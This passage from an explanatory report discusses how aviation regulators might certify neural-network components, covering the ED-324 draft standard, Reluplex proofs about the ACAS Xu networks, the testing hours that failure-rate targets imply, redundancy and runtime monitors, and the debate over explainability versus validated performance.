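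EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of ED-324 from 1 August until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The first release, limited to levels C and D, has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE at one point gave a target of 31 December 2025, and the committee's August slides gave June 2026. In June 2026, ELISA's slides from a workshop on software for safety-critical systems gave the end of 2026 (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, 2026). EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE plans further reports to accompany it, including one on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

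The draft, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, adds a layer of engineering between the aircraft system and the software or chip. In this layer, developers write requirements for the learned component, manage the data, design and train the model, check that the requirements are right, and verify the model against them. They then hand the result to existing processes such as DO-178C. Much of this, including the W shape and the vocabulary, matches EASA's learning assurance. The committee named explainability as a concern in 2021, but none of the main processes in this outline is specifically about explanation.

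EASA is concerned that the standard may not be ready in time for the agency's own rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA's objection is serious because a team can follow every step correctly and still produce a detector that depends on approach lights. But tests of the finished model can also miss that dependence, which a review of how the team collected its images might catch.

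### Proving what a network will do

For a small network, engineers can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly on every input in a range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the distance, direction, speed and heading of another aircraft to give one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six hidden layers.

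Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that can check statements about such networks. The idea is easiest to see with a single neuron. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and calculates

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

f = 3 − h

An engineer wants to prove that f never falls below 2. If 2x − 1 is negative or zero, then h is 0 and f is 3. If 2x − 1 is positive, then h equals 2x − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 2. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x, so the statement always holds.

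With two possible cases for each neuron, 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Once a program has fixed the case for every neuron, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks the rule. Reluplex saves time by choosing a neuron's case only when it has to, which lets it skip many of the choices. If it finds an input that breaks the rule, it reports that input, and if it rules out every possibility, the rule holds.

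| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, do not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the network checked |
| If it is far enough away, advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for the network checked |
| If the height difference is large, never advise a strong turn | The program ran out of time |
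| If the height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | Broken, with an example |

No number of tests could have established the first three results, and the last one gave engineers a specific fault to repair. The proofs also answer some causal questions. If a network advises a strong right turn at every speed in a range, changing the speed within that range does not change the advice. Similarly, proving that a runway detector finds the runway at every brightness of the approach lights, including zero, would show that detection does not depend on the lights. The proof would not require knowing what the neurons represent.

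But the method has limits. Katz and colleagues proved that checking this kind of network is NP-complete, which means that, as far as anyone knows, the time required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Some of their proofs took many hours. Later programs handle much larger networks, but mostly to prove narrower statements, such as that small changes to one particular image will not change the answer. Reluplex also calculated with rounded numbers, so its results were not proofs in the strictest sense.

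Writing the rule is a larger problem. A program can work with "the other aircraft is near and on the left" because it describes the network's inputs, but "there is a runway in this picture" has no definition in terms of pixels. Engineers could prove that a runway detector tolerates slight noise in a million photographs, but not that it recognises every runway. Even for ACAS Xu, the rules in the table concern one piece of advice at a time, so showing that two aircraft will never collide also requires a model of how they respond to a series of advice.

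### Three billion hours without a failure

Where proof is impossible, an applicant has to fall back on testing. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below λ, the applicant must test for long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure. That chance is e^(−λT) for a test of length T, and setting it to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. The table applies this to the failure rates that aviation conventionally associates with three grades of hazard, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

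| Consequence of failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Hours required without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Testing would also have to start again for a new version of the network, unless the applicant could show that the old results still applied. Conventional software could not pass this test either, but it has a line-by-line record to support it, which a neural network lacks. The network's applicant may therefore need the test results more, yet have no better way to obtain them.

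Simulation makes the number of hours manageable. Ten thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would finish all three billion in about four months. But the result would describe simulated flights, so the applicant would also need evidence that the simulator omits no condition that would cause a failure as often as once in a billion hours. For example, if simulated airports always switched on their lights, the detector's fault would never appear in the test.

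Another approach is to combine two systems. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But two networks that learned from the same images are unlikely to be independent, because the same conditions, such as an unlit runway, could cause both to fail. If the second fails in just 1% of the cases in which the first fails, the combined rate is one in ten million hours, a thousand times worse.

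The applicant could instead add a simple monitor that engineers can check by conventional means, with a safe backup that takes over when the monitor detects a problem. The FAA, which is studying this idea, asks why the backup is not the main system if it can guarantee safety. A reasonable answer for a landing aircraft is that the backup abandons the approach, which is usually safe but does not get the aircraft onto the runway. The monitor still needs an independent source of information to detect the network's errors.

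### Is validated performance enough?

Some writers on medicine argue that good performance matters more than explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trials showed that these drugs helped, which was reason enough to use them. London adds that medicine's causal theories are often incomplete, so requiring an explanation can favour a treatment with a convincing theory over one that works. In this view, regulators should require careful validation and restrict each system to the task on which it has proved accurate.

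Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the shortcomings of explanation methods. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they discuss a heat map of a chest X-ray in which a network has detected pneumonia. The map shows which area was important to the network's decision but not what the network found there, and a doctor is likely to assume that it found what a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods can justify a decision about an individual patient, and consider thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, a more direct way to make systems safe. They still see explanations as useful for finding faults and auditing systems.

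The comparison with drugs supports the view that nobody should withhold a well-tested system only because its workings are obscure, but it has limits. A drug acts on human bodies, which are much alike from one hospital to the next, whereas an image network may rely on a feature, such as a chest drain or a row of lights, that is common in one place and absent in another. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious harm can also show that the risk is below about one in 1,000, which is good enough for many treatments, but the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is a million times lower.

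Even a level C function can meet its numerical limit and still have a dangerous fault. Suppose one approach in 20,000 is to an unlit runway, and the detector misses every unlit runway but no others. Its failure rate is one in 20,000, which is within a limit of one in 10,000. If the applicant tests it on 30,000 randomly chosen approaches, there is a 22% chance that none will be to an unlit runway. In service, the failures would cluster, because when a power cut puts out the lights at an airport, the detector would fail on every aircraft that tries to land there.

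Researchers at the University of York have worked out how explanations could help with such faults. In *Artificial Intelligence Explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues match explanation methods to the people who need them and insist that these methods accompany an account of the human decisions made during development. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues then use explanation methods to produce evidence for the safety case of a system that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator. A developer might, for instance, claim that the advice depends on clinically sensible measurements and support the claim with a ranking of the inputs. The paper concludes that such methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves.

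This is not far from the position of Ghassemi and colleagues, who also accept explanations as a way to find faults. The two positions differ mainly in how much a safety argument may rest on explanations. As with saliency maps, a strange ranking of the inputs is more useful than a sensible-looking one. If a method suggests that the runway detector responds to the lights, engineers who might not otherwise have thought to test unlit runways can collect 300 images of them and run the detector on those. The result is behavioural evidence, and it remains valid even if the explanation that prompted the test was wrong.
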